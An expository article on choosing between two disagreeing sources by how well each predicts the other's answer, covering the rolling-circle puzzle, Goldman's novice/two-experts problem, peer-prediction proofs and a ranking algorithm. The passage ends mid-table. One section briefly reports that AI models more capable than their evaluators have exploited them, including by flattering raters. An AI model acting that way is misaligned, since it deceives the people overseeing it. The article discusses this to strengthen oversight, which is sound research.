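# Identifying the more knowledgeable of two sources by how well each predicts the other's mistakes

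## Choosing between two sources who know more than you

A person who cannot assess two rival answers may still be able to find out which of the two people giving them knows more, by asking each to predict what the other will say and comparing the predictions with the answers. The reasoning is that someone who knows more can often predict how someone who knows less will think, including their mistakes, while the less knowledgeable person cannot do the same for them. Here, the *sources* are the two parties with rival answers, the *judge* is the person or AI model that has to choose between them, and a *meta-prediction* is a source's prediction of somebody else's answer. The method belongs to *peer prediction*, a family of techniques that score answers by their statistical relation to other people's answers when nobody can look up the truth. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll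 and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models.

### The rolling circle

A geometry puzzle shows the effect. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a fixed circle of radius 3 without slipping. How many full turns does the small circle make? The correct answer is 4, but most people say 3 because the large circumference is three times the small one.

The College Board, which sponsors the SAT, an American college admissions test, got this question wrong. It put the question in the exam of 1 May 1982 with the choices 3/2, 3, 6, 9/2 and 9, and intended 3 as the answer. According to Education Week's *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (1982), three New York high-school students separately proved that the correct answer was not on the list. The Board then explained that the small circle would make three turns along a straight line of the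 same length, but that going around the large circle adds one more. Scientific American's *The SAT Problem That Everybody Got Wrong* illustrates the extra turn with a coin rolled around a poppy seed, which covers almost no distance but still turns once. If the small circle has radius 1, its centre travels around a circle of radius 3 + 1 = 4. That path is four times as long as the small circle's circumference, so the small circle makes four turns. In general, a circle of radius r rolling around the outside of a circle of radius R makes R/r + 1 turns.

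The question does not fix a frame of reference, as Wainer, Wadkins and Rogers (1983) pointed out in *Was There One Distractor Too Many?* after studying the item's results for more than 100,000 examinees. Counting turns relative to the line joining the two centres gives 3, and counting them relative to the page gives 4. Almost nobody noticed the ambiguity, so it does not explain why people say 3.

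Now suppose Alice says 4 and Bob says 3. Alice very probably thought of 3 first. *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2021) suggests that people usually try a quick, intuitive method before a careful one. Of the university students given the puzzle in that study, 134 answered 3 and 16 answered 4. Someone who reaches 4 has usually considered 3 already and can guess that many others stopped there. Bob never got past 3, so if someone asks him what Alice will say, he will most likely say 3 again. Even if he suspects a trick, he has no good way of telling whether it leads to 4, 6 or 9. This often holds, but a person who thinks at once of the path of the centre may never consider 3.

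### The novice and the two experts

Philosophers have studied the judge's problem without using meta-predictions. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called it the novice/two-experts problem. A novice hears two experts contradict each other on a subject where he has no opinions, or none that he trusts enough to use. He therefore can't check their claims against his own beliefs, as a scientist can when assessing another scientist. Goldman compares him to a juror who did not see the crime but can find out whether each of two eyewitnesses was really there and how good their eyesight is. He listed five kinds of evidence that might similarly help a novice judge experts: the arguments the two experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the two by third parties (credentials included), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

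Experts' arguments help a novice choose between them less than one would hope. Much of an expert's case consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth the novice cannot check. The novice is equally ill-equipped to judge whether those statements support the conclusion. Goldman allows that winning the exchange is some indirect evidence of expertise. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is unconvinced, because he expects a well-prepared debater to outshine any genuine expert who is not also a skilled debater.

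Counting the other experts on each side runs into a problem of independence, which Goldman works out with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence. Suppose expert X believes a claim H, and Y then agrees. Y's agreement adds to the evidence for H only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

A disciple who repeats whatever his guru believes fails this condition, and so do a thousand such disciples. A colleague who follows X 80 per cent of the time also fails it if that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. To check the condition, the novice would have to know how each expert formed the opinion. Levy adds that scientists properly rely on one another all the time, and that only an insider can tell when those in a field do so too much.

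Third-party appraisals mostly replace one problem with another, because the novice now has to decide which appraisers to trust. Grundmann argues in *Experts* that counting only the votes of experts is circular, since the novice must already know who the experts are. He proposes trusting science as an institution that selects competent people, and then following the majority among them. That is sensible advice about climate change, but it doesn't help a judge whose two sources both belong to the institution and disagree on a question that its other members have not considered.

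Evidence of interests and biases is easier to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice can often look up who funded a report. But frequently both experts have something to gain, and if a whole field shares a bias, the novice will see no difference between them. An apparent lack of bias is also weak evidence of knowledge, as Grundmann observes, since plenty of honest and impartial people are not experts.

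That leaves track records, which Goldman thought might be the novice's best evidence. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether it was true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. In Goldman's terms, the statement changes from esoteric to *exoteric*, meaning that laypeople can then check it. A forecaster who is repeatedly right about such things has some special knowledge, and people can establish this without learning any astronomy.

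Many disputes never produce an event, like an eclipse, that would show which source was right. A juror cannot research the past performance of the expert witnesses. Grundmann notes that mathematics, history and philosophy are not predictive in the required sense. Even when there is a record, it may be ambiguous. Levy points out that if your new brake pads work well, you have evidence that your mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing.

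### When everyone can see the track records

Track records have another weakness besides lack of access. In *Track Records*, Huang uses a computer to simulate scientists who estimate how often a coin lands heads. Each tosses the coin once per round and updates on the result, some more clumsily than others, and all past predictions are public and correctly scored. In the baseline version, the scientists rate one another but don't change their own estimates based on what the others think. Over time, recognition comes to match accuracy, so a novice who trusted the most recognised scientist would do well.

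In the other version, the scientists also move their beliefs towards those of the best performers. Average accuracy then falls below that of the scientists who ignored each other, and the correlation between recognition and accuracy becomes much weaker. Some scientists lead by luck in the early rounds, and others copy them. Soon everybody believes nearly the same thing, and their records no longer show who is more accurate. If the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, a run of tosses will hardly distinguish someone who believes 70 per cent from someone who believes 72. When Huang made the scientists wait fifty rounds before listening to anyone, accuracy improved greatly, but the correlation still weakened once they began to copy.

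This result comes from a model with one coin and one rule for averaging opinions. Huang acknowledges that a rival model, in which scientists learn more slowly whom to consult, gives a more optimistic result. A judge comparing two sources can still learn from it that a good record may reflect luck or whom the source listened to.

Levy goes further and proposes that philosophers stop trying to solve the novice's problem. He argues that applying any of Goldman's criteria to a live dispute takes the expertise that the novice lacks. People use the criteria, but only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust the people those universities certify, and someone who trusts different institutions will reason the same way from there. Levy would rather change the environment, for instance by making experts more visible than charlatans.

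Levy's argument is persuasive for criteria that require a judgement about the field, such as whether its members are too deferential, but it has less force against Goldman's eclipse example. Levy concedes that some records are easy for anyone to read, but replies that disputes with such records do not last, because people have already used the records to settle them. It would therefore help the judge to have a new question that is hard to answer in advance, easy to check afterwards, and available in any dispute, such as "What will the other source say?"

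### The two-way prediction test

The slides that Qiu, Carroll and Allen prepared for *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, begin with the circle puzzle. Each audience member is to write down a numerical answer and the most likely answer of a random person in the room. The slides then move to two people, Alice and Bob. Alice gives her answer A and her prediction a of Bob's answer, while Bob gives his answer B and his prediction b of Alice's. The *two-way prediction test* ranks Alice as the stronger expert if she predicts Bob's answer correctly (a = B) and he does not predict hers (b ≠ A). It ranks Bob as the stronger expert in the reverse case. Qiu, Carroll and Allen credit the underlying idea to earlier work on peer prediction.

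Each prediction can be right or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes. With Alice answering 4 and Bob answering 3, they look like this:

| Alice predicts that Bob says | Bob predicts that Alice says | Who predicted correctly | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Alice only | Alice |
| 4 | 4 | Bob only | Bob |
| 3 | 4 | Both | None |
| 4 | 3 | Neither | None |

The test favours the right answer when only Alice predicts correctly, but it favours the wrong one when only Bob does. This could happen if Alice learned the solution at school and assumes everyone knows it, while Bob has heard of people who say 4 and thinks they are confused. The result therefore gives the judge evidence about who knows more, but doesn't prove that the favoured answer is true.

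If both sources predict correctly, perhaps because they have argued about the puzzle before, the judge learns that each understands the other's position. If neither does, each has probably assumed that the other thinks the same way. In both cases the judge has no reason to prefer either source, and he cannot assess their answers himself.

The judge needs the test only when A and B differ, and in those cases a source who predicts agreement is bound to be wrong. To win, a source must both expect disagreement and name the other's answer. On a yes-or-no question there is only one way to disagree, so a source who always expects disagreement will look perceptive without knowing anything. The circle puzzle is more demanding because Bob might say 2, 6 or 9. Goldman makes a similar remark about track records, that a doctor who picks the right drug from tens of thousands is unlikely to have done it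 by luck.

### What the judge needs to know, and who the judge might be

To apply the test, the judge compares each source's prediction with the other's answer (a with B, and b with A). He can do this for the circle puzzle without knowing the right answer, or even what a radius is. But he must make sure that each source commits to a prediction before hearing the other's answer, and he must be able to recognise when a prediction and an answer mean the same thing, which is trivial for numbers but harder for prose. He also needs some reason to believe that the source that predicts the other better knows more about the question, and he cannot get that from the comparison itself.

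Qiu and colleagues want judges who supervise AI to use the test. Developers commonly train and evaluate language models on feedback from people, or from other models whose own training relied on human feedback. This works while the evaluator can tell a good answer from a bad one. A model that is better than its evaluators at the task can exploit them, and Qiu and colleagues cite experiments in which models have done this, including by flattering the people who rate them. The human supervisor is then in the position of Goldman's novice but lacks some of the usual evidence, because a model has no career to inspect and its record on questions people can mark may be a poor guide to how it does on questions they can't.

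According to the slides, a supervisor could compare the outputs of two superhuman models without knowing the right answer, and a developer could use the comparison as a reward during training, in the hope that it would be harder to game than human approval. AI debate, in which two models argue for rival answers before a judge, is another approach to the same problem.

### Scoring a prediction, and starting from the same place

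The simple test wastes information because it takes only one guess from each source. Alice may think it 70 per cent likely that Bob says 3 and 20 per cent likely that he says 6. If she reports probabilities, the judge needs a way to score them, and a poorly chosen method will reward her for misreporting. A *proper scoring rule* gives her the best expected score when she reports her real probabilities.

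Huang's simulation uses the Brier score, a well-known proper scoring rule. For a forecast p that a coin lands heads, the score is 1 − (p − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A forecast of 30 per cent scores 0.51 if the coin lands heads and 0.91 if it lands tails. Someone who believes 30 per cent and says so can expect 0.3 × 0.51 + 0.7 × 0.91 = 0.79. If she announces 50 per cent instead, her expected score is 0.75, and if she announces zero it is 0.70. If the score were just the probability she gave to the actual outcome, honesty would score 0.58 on average and announcing zero would score 0.70, so she would do better by exaggerating. Qiu and colleagues use another proper rule, the logarithmic one, where the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Their system uses it to reward a *third-party predictor*, a separate model that uses one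 source's answer to predict another's.

A scoring rule alone does not establish that the better predictor knows more. That conclusion depends on assumptions that Qiu and colleagues list in the slides. The sources must be honest, because the simple test does not stop Alice and Bob from lying. They must reason as good Bayesians, revising their probabilities correctly as evidence comes in. They must also have a *common prior*, meaning they start from the same probabilities and differ only in the evidence they have since seen. If Alice and Bob began with different expectations about how people think, she might predict him badly even if she knew far more about the question. People have different life histories and developers train models on different data, so the paper calls the common prior unrealistic and the biggest barrier to using peer prediction in practice. The assumption is useful because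 it allows a proof. The clearest case is *nested information*, where one source has all the other's information and more, and can in principle work out what the other will conclude.

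## Why the better-informed party can predict the other, and not the reverse

Suppose two weather forecasters, Alice and Bob, start from the same probabilities and study the same satellite pictures. Alice then receives a report from a ship at sea. She can work out exactly what Bob's forecast will be, because it is the one she would have given before the report. Bob can't work out hers, because he doesn't know what the ship reported. Kong (2024), in *Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation*, proves this in a few lines.

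### The proof

Let s be the evidence both Alice and Bob have seen, t the evidence only Alice has seen, and W the event they are forecasting. Bob's forecast is P(W | s), the probability of W given s. Alice has also seen s and shares Bob's prior, so she can calculate his forecast exactly. Her own forecast, P(W | s, t), may be very different.

Bob does not know t. If someone asks what he expects Alice to forecast, he has to go through every value t could have, work out what she would then believe, and average the results according to how likely each value is:

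Σ P(t | s) × P(W | s, t) = Σ P(W and t | s) = P(W | s)

The sums run over all possible values of t. The result is Bob's own forecast, by the law of iterated expectations. If Bob thought Alice's extra evidence would raise his estimate on average, he would already have a reason to raise it. He may be certain that she disagrees with him and still have no idea whether her estimate is higher or lower than his.

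So if the judge asks both sources what they expect the other to forecast, both will name Bob's forecast. In Kong's example, the better-informed forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, the less-informed one gives 30 per cent, and each expects the other to say 30 per cent. Under Kong's rule, the judge adopts the first source's forecast if that source exactly predicted the second's, and otherwise adopts the second's.

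Without these expectations, the judge can't always match the better-informed forecast, even if he knows that one source has all the other's evidence. Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, studied a judge who sees only the two forecasts and tries to get as close as possible to the better-informed one. Whatever rule he uses, there are situations where his average squared error is at least 0.0225, equivalent to missing by 15 percentage points. With the expectations, Kong's rule reduces the error to zero.

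### Extra evidence and scores

A judge who scores predictions also needs to know that extra evidence will improve a source's score. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, prove a lemma to that effect. Two people with a common prior are forecasting the same quantity Y. One sees X, and the other sees both X and Z. Then under a proper scoring rule S,

E[S(Y, P(Y | X, Z))] ≥ E[S(Y, P(Y | X))]

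where E is the average over everything that might happen. To see why, fix particular values x and z. Given both, the chances of each value of Y are P(Y | x, z), and a proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to whoever announces exactly those chances. The better-informed person does so. The other announces P(Y | x) whatever z happens to be, and so can do no better. Since this holds for every x and z, it holds on average. The two expected scores are equal only if Z never changes the forecast.

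This lemma doesn't quite justify the two-way prediction test, because the lemma compares two forecasts of the same thing. The test compares Alice's forecast of Bob with Bob's forecast of Alice, and one of them may be harder to predict than the other. If Bob answers by tossing a coin, Alice will predict him badly however much she knows. The test still works with nested information, because Alice has seen everything Bob's answer depends on. If he reasons from it predictably, she gets the maximum score and he can at best tie with her. The lemma applies directly only if the judge asks both of them to predict a third person.

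### Alice and Bob in numbers

Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no. Bob sees a clue that is right 60 per cent of the time. Alice sees Bob's clue and a second one that is right 80 per cent of the time, and the clues' errors are independent. Alice and Bob both know how reliable each clue is.

Bob answers as his clue suggests. Alice has odds of 3 to 2 from his clue and 4 to 1 from her own, so whenever they conflict she follows her own. This gives four cases:

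| Bob's clue | Alice's own clue | How often | Who answers correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% | Both |
| Wrong | Right | 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% | Alice |
| Right | Wrong | 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% | Bob |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% | Neither |

Alice always predicts Bob correctly. Bob's best prediction is that she will agree with him, which is right in the first and last rows, or 56 per cent of the time. Alice therefore predicts better than Bob on the other 44 per cent of questions, and Bob never predicts better than Alice. The chance that neither predicts better on any of five questions is 0.56⁵, or about 5.5 per cent.

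The law of iterated expectations holds here too. If Alice's clue agrees with Bob's, her odds in favour of his answer are 6 to 1, a probability of 6/7. If it conflicts, her odds are 3 to 8, a probability of 3/11. On average, Bob expects her belief to be 0.56 × 6/7 + 0.44 × 3/11 = 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60, which is the same as his own. Alice's actual belief is always either 86 or 27 per cent, so it never equals the average he expects.

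The Brier scores are consistent with the lemma. Bob's forecasts of the right answer average 0.76 and Alice's about 0.84, where a higher score is better. Kong's rule, which uses the probabilities, would pick Alice on every question, even when she and Bob give the same answer, because she always predicts his 60 per cent and he never predicts her 86 or 27 per cent. But the rule requires predictions to match exactly, and they may not if people round their probabilities.

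### Knowing more and being right

Alice and Bob disagree on 44 per cent of questions, and on these the test picks Alice. She is right on about 73 per cent of them (32 of every 44), and Bob is right on the rest. When the two agree, she is right 86 per cent of the time, which brings her overall accuracy to 80 per cent. Alice is therefore less reliable than usual on the disagreements, which are the questions the judge needs help with.

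In this example the test always correctly identifies who knows more. Alice has better evidence on every question, including the 12 per cent where it misleads her and Bob's weak clue is right. A judge who adopts her answer is making the best available choice, but will be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

The number of verdicts in Alice's favour also doesn't measure her advantage. Suppose her second clue were right only 65 per cent of the time. She would still follow it over Bob's clue, and they would disagree on 47 per cent of questions, so the test would pick her slightly more often than before. But she would be right in only 55 per cent of those disagreements.

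### More accurate evidence, or the same evidence and more

Statisticians usually compare sources of evidence with a definition that Blackwell adopted in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). An *experiment* here is anything that produces an observation whose probabilities depend on the truth, such as Bob's clue. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a person who has the first can do at least as well as a person who has the second. Blackwell proved that the first is more informative whenever someone can simulate the second by adding randomness to the result of the first. He also proved the converse for questions with two possible answers, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) extended it to the general case. Economists call the added randomness a *garbling*, the term used in *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026).

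Alice's 80 per cent clue is more informative than Bob's by this definition. If she reverses it at random one time in three, she gets a clue that is right 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 60 per cent of the time, the same as his.

Alice can simulate a clue as unreliable as Bob's, but this doesn't help her predict him if she sees only her own clue. The simulated clue will err as often as Bob's, but often on different questions, so it will match his on only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of questions. She would do better to guess that Bob agrees with her, which is right 56 per cent of the time. Bob's best guess is also that they agree, so on every question both predictions are right or both are wrong. The test therefore cannot show which of them knows more, although Alice is right 80 per cent of the time and Bob only 60.

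Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2022), in *Information Hierarchies*, distinguish two meanings of "A is better informed than B". It may mean that A's evidence is more accurate, or that A knows everything B knows. The second implies the first, but the first doesn't imply the second. If A's evidence is more accurate in Blackwell's sense, one can always describe a situation where it is equally accurate and also includes B's, but A and B may not be in that situation. With more people, such a situation may not even be possible. Brooks and colleagues construct a case where A's evidence is more accurate than B's and C's, and theirs is more accurate than D's, but the evidence can't all be nested, with each person also knowing everything the less accurate ones know. When D puts the probability of an event at 1/6, nesting through B would mean that A is never certain of the event, while nesting through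 C would mean that she sometimes is. A judge with several sources therefore can't assume that the more accurate ones can predict the less accurate ones.

In the extreme case, Alice knows the right answer for certain but has no idea what Bob has seen. No further evidence could improve her decisions. *Comparisons of Signals* (2024), by the same three economists, gives the condition under which one source of evidence is worth more than another whatever else the user can consult. Each of its results must either reveal the truth or include the corresponding result of the weaker source. The two are equally good for making decisions, but knowing only the truth is useless for the two-way test, because Alice and Bob both predict agreement and the judge learns nothing.

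He can learn more by asking for probabilities. In the example with separate clues, suppose Alice puts yes at 80 per cent and Bob puts it at 40. Kong estimates the starting probability μ by averaging what each expects the other to report, here 51.2 and 46.4 per cent, and then combines the forecasts f₁ and f₂ as

(1 − μ)f₁f₂ / [(1 − μ)f₁f₂ + μ(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)]

This gives about 74 per cent for yes. Someone who had seen both clues would say 73, while a simple average of the forecasts gives 60. Kong estimates that a refined version of this rule has a worst-case average squared error of at most 0.00255, against at least 0.0225 for any rule that uses only the forecasts. Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, show that with an unlimited crowd and a yes-or-no question, the judge can recover the truth from everyone's beliefs and two people's expectations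 of the average belief, if those two disagree about the question. These methods pool what the sources know, so the judge doesn't have to decide which of them knows more.

### Does nesting ever happen?

One person's evidence rarely contains all of another's. Kong and Schoenebeck argue for a weaker claim, that people who bring more expertise or effort to a task know the beliefs of those who bring less. Their running example is students grading one another's essays. A lazy grader checks the length, a less lazy one also notices the grammar and style, and a conscientious one judges the quality of the argument. In their model, nobody can judge the argument without also noticing the writing, so the conscientious grader has an idea of what the others saw.

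The model also covers puzzles like the rolling circle, where Alice and Bob have read the same words. In these puzzles, the results of different ways of thinking about the question serve as the evidence. If Alice can't reach 4 without first trying the method that gives 3, she has Bob's evidence as well as her own.

But two people using the same method may still get different results, and Kong and Schoenebeck allow for that. In their illustrative numbers, a grader judges an essay's writing correctly 90 per cent of the time and its quality correctly 70 per cent of the time, and writing and quality are both good or both bad in 80 per cent of essays. If Bob grades on the writing and Alice on the quality, Alice's impression of the writing matches Bob's 82 per cent of the time, so she predicts his grade that often. Bob's impression of the writing matches her grade about 60 per cent of the time.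 The asymmetry remains but is no longer perfect. The test picks Alice on 31 per cent of essays and Bob on 9 per cent. Bob wins only when the two give the same grade and Alice wrongly expected a different one.

### Carol, who trusts noise

The proof also assumes that each source uses evidence correctly. Suppose Carol sees Bob's clue and, instead of Alice's second clue, one unrelated to the answer. She thinks this clue is right 80 per cent of the time, but it is right only half the time.

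Carol reasons as Alice did, following her own clue whenever it conflicts with Bob's. She always predicts Bob's answer correctly, while he expects her to agree with him and is right half the time. The test therefore picks Carol on 50 per cent of questions and never picks Bob, so her record looks even better than Alice's. But Carol's clue is worthless, so when the two disagree, Bob is still right 60 per cent of the time and Carol 40 per cent.

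The lemma is still correct. Carol has everything Bob has and more, and if she knew what her extra clue was worth, she would ignore it, give the same answers as Bob and score as well as he does. Trusting it worsens her average Brier score for the right answer to about 0.67, compared with 0.76 for Bob and 0.75 for someone who knew nothing and always said 50 per cent. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) points out that Blackwell's comparison is defined only for perfectly calibrated forecasters, meaning that of the things they call 80 per cent likely, 80 per cent happen. Carol is badly calibrated, but the judge can't discover this without knowing some of the right answers.

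She fully understands Bob's view but has persuaded herself of a worse one. Real people sometimes do this, such as when they know the standard view of a subject and reject it for a bad reason.

### Different starting points

The assumption of a common prior can also fail. Suppose Alice again has both clues, and Bob starts out believing that yes is only 25 per cent likely, although yes is the right answer half the time. A clue for yes raises his belief to one third, so he answers no to everything. Each source assumes that the other started from the same prior as they did. Alice therefore expects Bob to follow his clue, and is wrong half the time. Bob expects Alice to say no every time, and is also wrong half the time. The test picks each of them on 22 per cent of questions, so over a long series it would end in a tie, even though Alice is right 80 per cent of the time and Bob 50 per cent.

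If Alice knew Bob's prior, she would again predict him perfectly. This half of the derivation therefore works without a common prior, as long as the better-informed source knows the other's. The other half, about what Bob can predict of Alice, does change. Suppose Bob has seen a clue for yes and knows that Alice started at 50 per cent. That clue alone would take her to 60, and he expects her second clue to bring her back to about 51, closer to his own opinion. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents a general theorem of this kind by Kartik, Lee and Suen. Under certain conditions on the evidence, people with different priors each expect further evidence to move the other towards their own view.

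### Vinge's principle

Writers on AI have a separate argument that Bob cannot predict Alice. According to *Vinge's Principle* on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. The standard example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict each of its moves, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In an account quoted in LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty*, he tried to write about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell replied that no one could write that story.

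This argument applies even when both sides have the same evidence. Deep Blue's opponent sees the same board and knows the same rules, but cannot work through as many positions. Kong's proof leaves out such limits by assuming that everyone draws every conclusion the evidence supports. Vinge's principle is therefore a better guide to hard puzzles, where the sources differ in how far they can reason. The principle assumes that the predictor has limited time. As one reader comments under the Arbital page, a person with unlimited patience could carry out Deep Blue's calculations on paper and predict every move.

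In the two-way test, though, the principle explains only why Bob will fail to predict Alice, not why she should succeed in predicting him. A grandmaster can be sure that a beginner will soon blunder without knowing which blunder it will be. The judge still needs something like nesting to conclude that Alice can predict Bob's mistakes.

Being hard to predict also doesn't prove skill. LessWrong's page describes a hypothetical player called RandomBlue, which chooses each move at random using the probabilities you would have given to Deep Blue's moves. You would predict both players equally well, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. Yudkowsky (2015) makes a similar point in *Cognitive uncontainability* about a program that looks for strategies where people find it hard to look, which may keep surprising them while being less competent than they are. The two-way test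 offers some protection against RandomBlue, which would also have to predict its opponent, but none against Carol, who can predict hers.

Yudkowsky mentions an exception for very simple domains. Anyone who has learned noughts and crosses can play it perfectly, and so can draw against a perfect player. Yes-or-no questions are similarly easy, so Bob can predict Alice's answers more than half the time without understanding her reasoning.

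### Running the test

Answers have to stay hidden until both predictions are in. If Bob hears Alice's answer first, he can repeat it as his prediction, and the test will never pick her. If he hears her prediction of his answer before he gives it, he can match it or deliberately contradict it. Qiu and colleagues list this influence of predictions on answers as an open problem.

The judge usually needs more than one question. With the original Alice and Bob, he needs eight to bring the chance of no verdict below 1 per cent. With the essay graders, his first verdict would be for Bob 22 per cent of the time. If he went with the majority of five verdicts, he would choose Alice about 92 per cent of the time, but he would need about a dozen essays. These figures assume that the sources' errors on different questions are independent and that the same source knows more throughout. If Alice is better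 at geometry and Bob at history, a judge who mixes the two subjects will learn very little about who is better at either.

The judge should also include questions on which the sources agree. Leaving them out would protect a source who always predicts disagreement on yes-or-no questions from losing when the answers match, even though it would have spared Alice her losses to Bob over the essays. If every question counts, such a source loses to one who always predicts agreement whenever their answers match, and wins whenever they differ. Bob and the original Alice give the same answer 56 per cent of the time, so Bob would lose more often than he won if he always predicted disagreement and she always predicted agreement.

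## Ranking answers by who predicts whom

Most people, asked which US state is closest to Africa, will say Florida. The right answer is Maine, which is much further east. Kong and Schoenebeck use this question and essay grading to illustrate their assumption that experts know what less expert people believe. Someone who has looked up the answer also knows that most people say Florida, while someone who says Florida usually has no reason to think of Maine.

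Kong and Schoenebeck used the assumption to design payments that reward experts for reporting unpopular answers, but didn't test it on anyone. Economists had already made a similar assumption about how people play games and compared it with what players do.

### Thinking a few steps ahead

In the beauty contest game, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If all the players reasoned perfectly and expected the same of each other, everyone would pick 0. In experiments, the average is typically between 20 and 35 (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004, *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*).

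*Level-k* models, which economists developed in the 1990s, explain this by supposing that people reason only a few steps ahead. Level-0 players pick at random, so their numbers average 50. A level-1 player assumes that everybody else is at level 0 and picks 33. A level-2 player assumes that everybody else is at level 1 and picks 22. In the *cognitive hierarchy* model of Camerer and colleagues, players instead consider all the levels below their own and know the relative frequency of each. Camerer and colleagues find that an average of 1.5 steps fits many games. With that average, a player who thinks two steps ahead believes that 40 per cent of the others choose at random and 60 per cent think one step ahead. He therefore expects the others' numbers to average 40 and picks 27.

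In both models, players understand only those who think fewer steps ahead than they do. Camerer and colleagues justify this by citing the limits of working memory and evidence that people overestimate their relative skill. Even a sophisticated player therefore misjudges the group as a whole, because he overlooks everyone who thinks at least as many steps ahead as he does.

Experiments partly support this picture. Gill and Prowse (2014), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, estimated how many steps people think ahead when they play repeatedly. Players with high cognitive ability reasoned further against abler opponents, while less able players did not adjust. Fehr and Huck found an ability threshold in the beauty contest. Players below it chose numbers from the whole range, whatever they believed about others' ability, while those above it avoided numbers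 over 50 and responded strongly to those beliefs. But *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) reports evidence that players underestimate each other only in some games.

Games also give players a reason to think about each other, while someone solving a geometry puzzle has none until a researcher asks for a prediction.

### From guesses to a ranking

Kong and colleagues used the assumption to rank the answers to a question. They ask each person for an answer and for a guess at what other people will answer. People can write any answer, give several guesses, or say that they don't know. The judge therefore doesn't have to list the options, which would require some idea of what the answer might be. The earlier "surprisingly popular" method needs such a list. In that method, people estimate what percentage will choose each option, and the judge selects the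 option that more people choose than predicted.

Kong and colleagues then merge equivalent answers, such as 0.5 and 50 per cent, and drop those that only one person or at most 3 per cent of people gave. Next they count how many people gave each combination of answer and guess. An earlier version of the paper, *Identifying Fast/Slow Thinking without Prior* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2021), includes the counts for the rolling circle. Here are three of the six answers:

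| | Guessed 4 | Guessed 3 | Guessed 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered 4 (16 people) | – | 11 | 0 |
| Answered 3 (134 people) | 4 | – | 28 |
| Answered 6 (27 people) | 0 | 13 | – |

The algorithm ignores the diagonal, where people's guesses match their own answers. It then looks for the best order of the answers, moving rows and columns together. In any order, the counts above the diagonal come from people who guessed an answer that ranks below their own. The algorithm squares these counts and adds them up, and the order with the largest total wins. Three answers have six possible orders:

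| Order, highest first | Squared counts above the diagonal | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 6 | 11² + 0² + 28² | 905 |
| 3, 4, 6 | 4² + 28² + 0² | 800 |
| 3, 6, 4 | 28² + 4² + 0² | 800 |
| 4, 6, 3 | 0² + 11² + 13² | 290 |
| 6, 4, 3 | 0² + 13² + 11² | 290 |
| 6, 3, 4 | 13² + 0² + 4² | 185 |

The best order puts 4 first, so the algorithm ranks 4 as the most sophisticated answer, although more than eight times as many people answered 3.

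The algorithm ranks all six answers in the order 4, 2, 3, 6, 9, 1. The right answer, 4, is well ahead of 3 but beats 2 by a single guess: one person who answered 4 guessed 2, and nobody who answered 2 guessed 4. Without that guess the two would have tied, and 4 would still have ranked first because the algorithm breaks ties in favour of the more popular answer. The wrong answer 2 comes second because five of the eight people who gave it guessed 3.

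Ten answers can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. The algorithm avoids trying them all by building the best order from the best orders of smaller sets of answers. It took 91 milliseconds for all the questions in the studies.

### The model behind the ranking

Kong and colleagues justify the algorithm with a model of how people think. Each person belongs to a type, and each type has its own way of working out an answer, which may be partly random. To guess what others will say, a person works through the problem in one of the ways she knows and reports the result. In matrix form, the model is

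M = WᵀΛW

M contains the probability of each combination of answer and guess. W contains the probability that each type arrives at each answer. Λ contains, for each pair of types t and t′, the probability that a person belongs to type t and makes her guess by thinking as type t′ would. Written out, the probability that someone answers a and guesses g is

M(a, g) = Σ W(t, a) × Λ(t, t′) × W(t′, g)

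where the sum runs over all pairs of types.

The key assumption is that Λ is *upper-triangular* when the types are ordered from most to least sophisticated. Every entry below the diagonal is zero, so nobody can think like a more sophisticated type. A sophisticated type may be able to think like those below it but, unlike in Kong and Schoenebeck's model, it doesn't have to know all of them. This allows for people who go straight to the best method without trying the others.

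In Kong and colleagues' own example, 70 per cent of people are intuitive thinkers, who arrive at 3 four times out of five and otherwise at 6. The other 30 per cent are careful thinkers, who always arrive at 4. Intuitive thinkers can only repeat their own method when they guess, while careful thinkers use each method half the time. The probabilities in M are then:

| | Guesses 4 | Guesses 3 | Guesses 6 |
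|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 4 | 15% | 12% | 3% |
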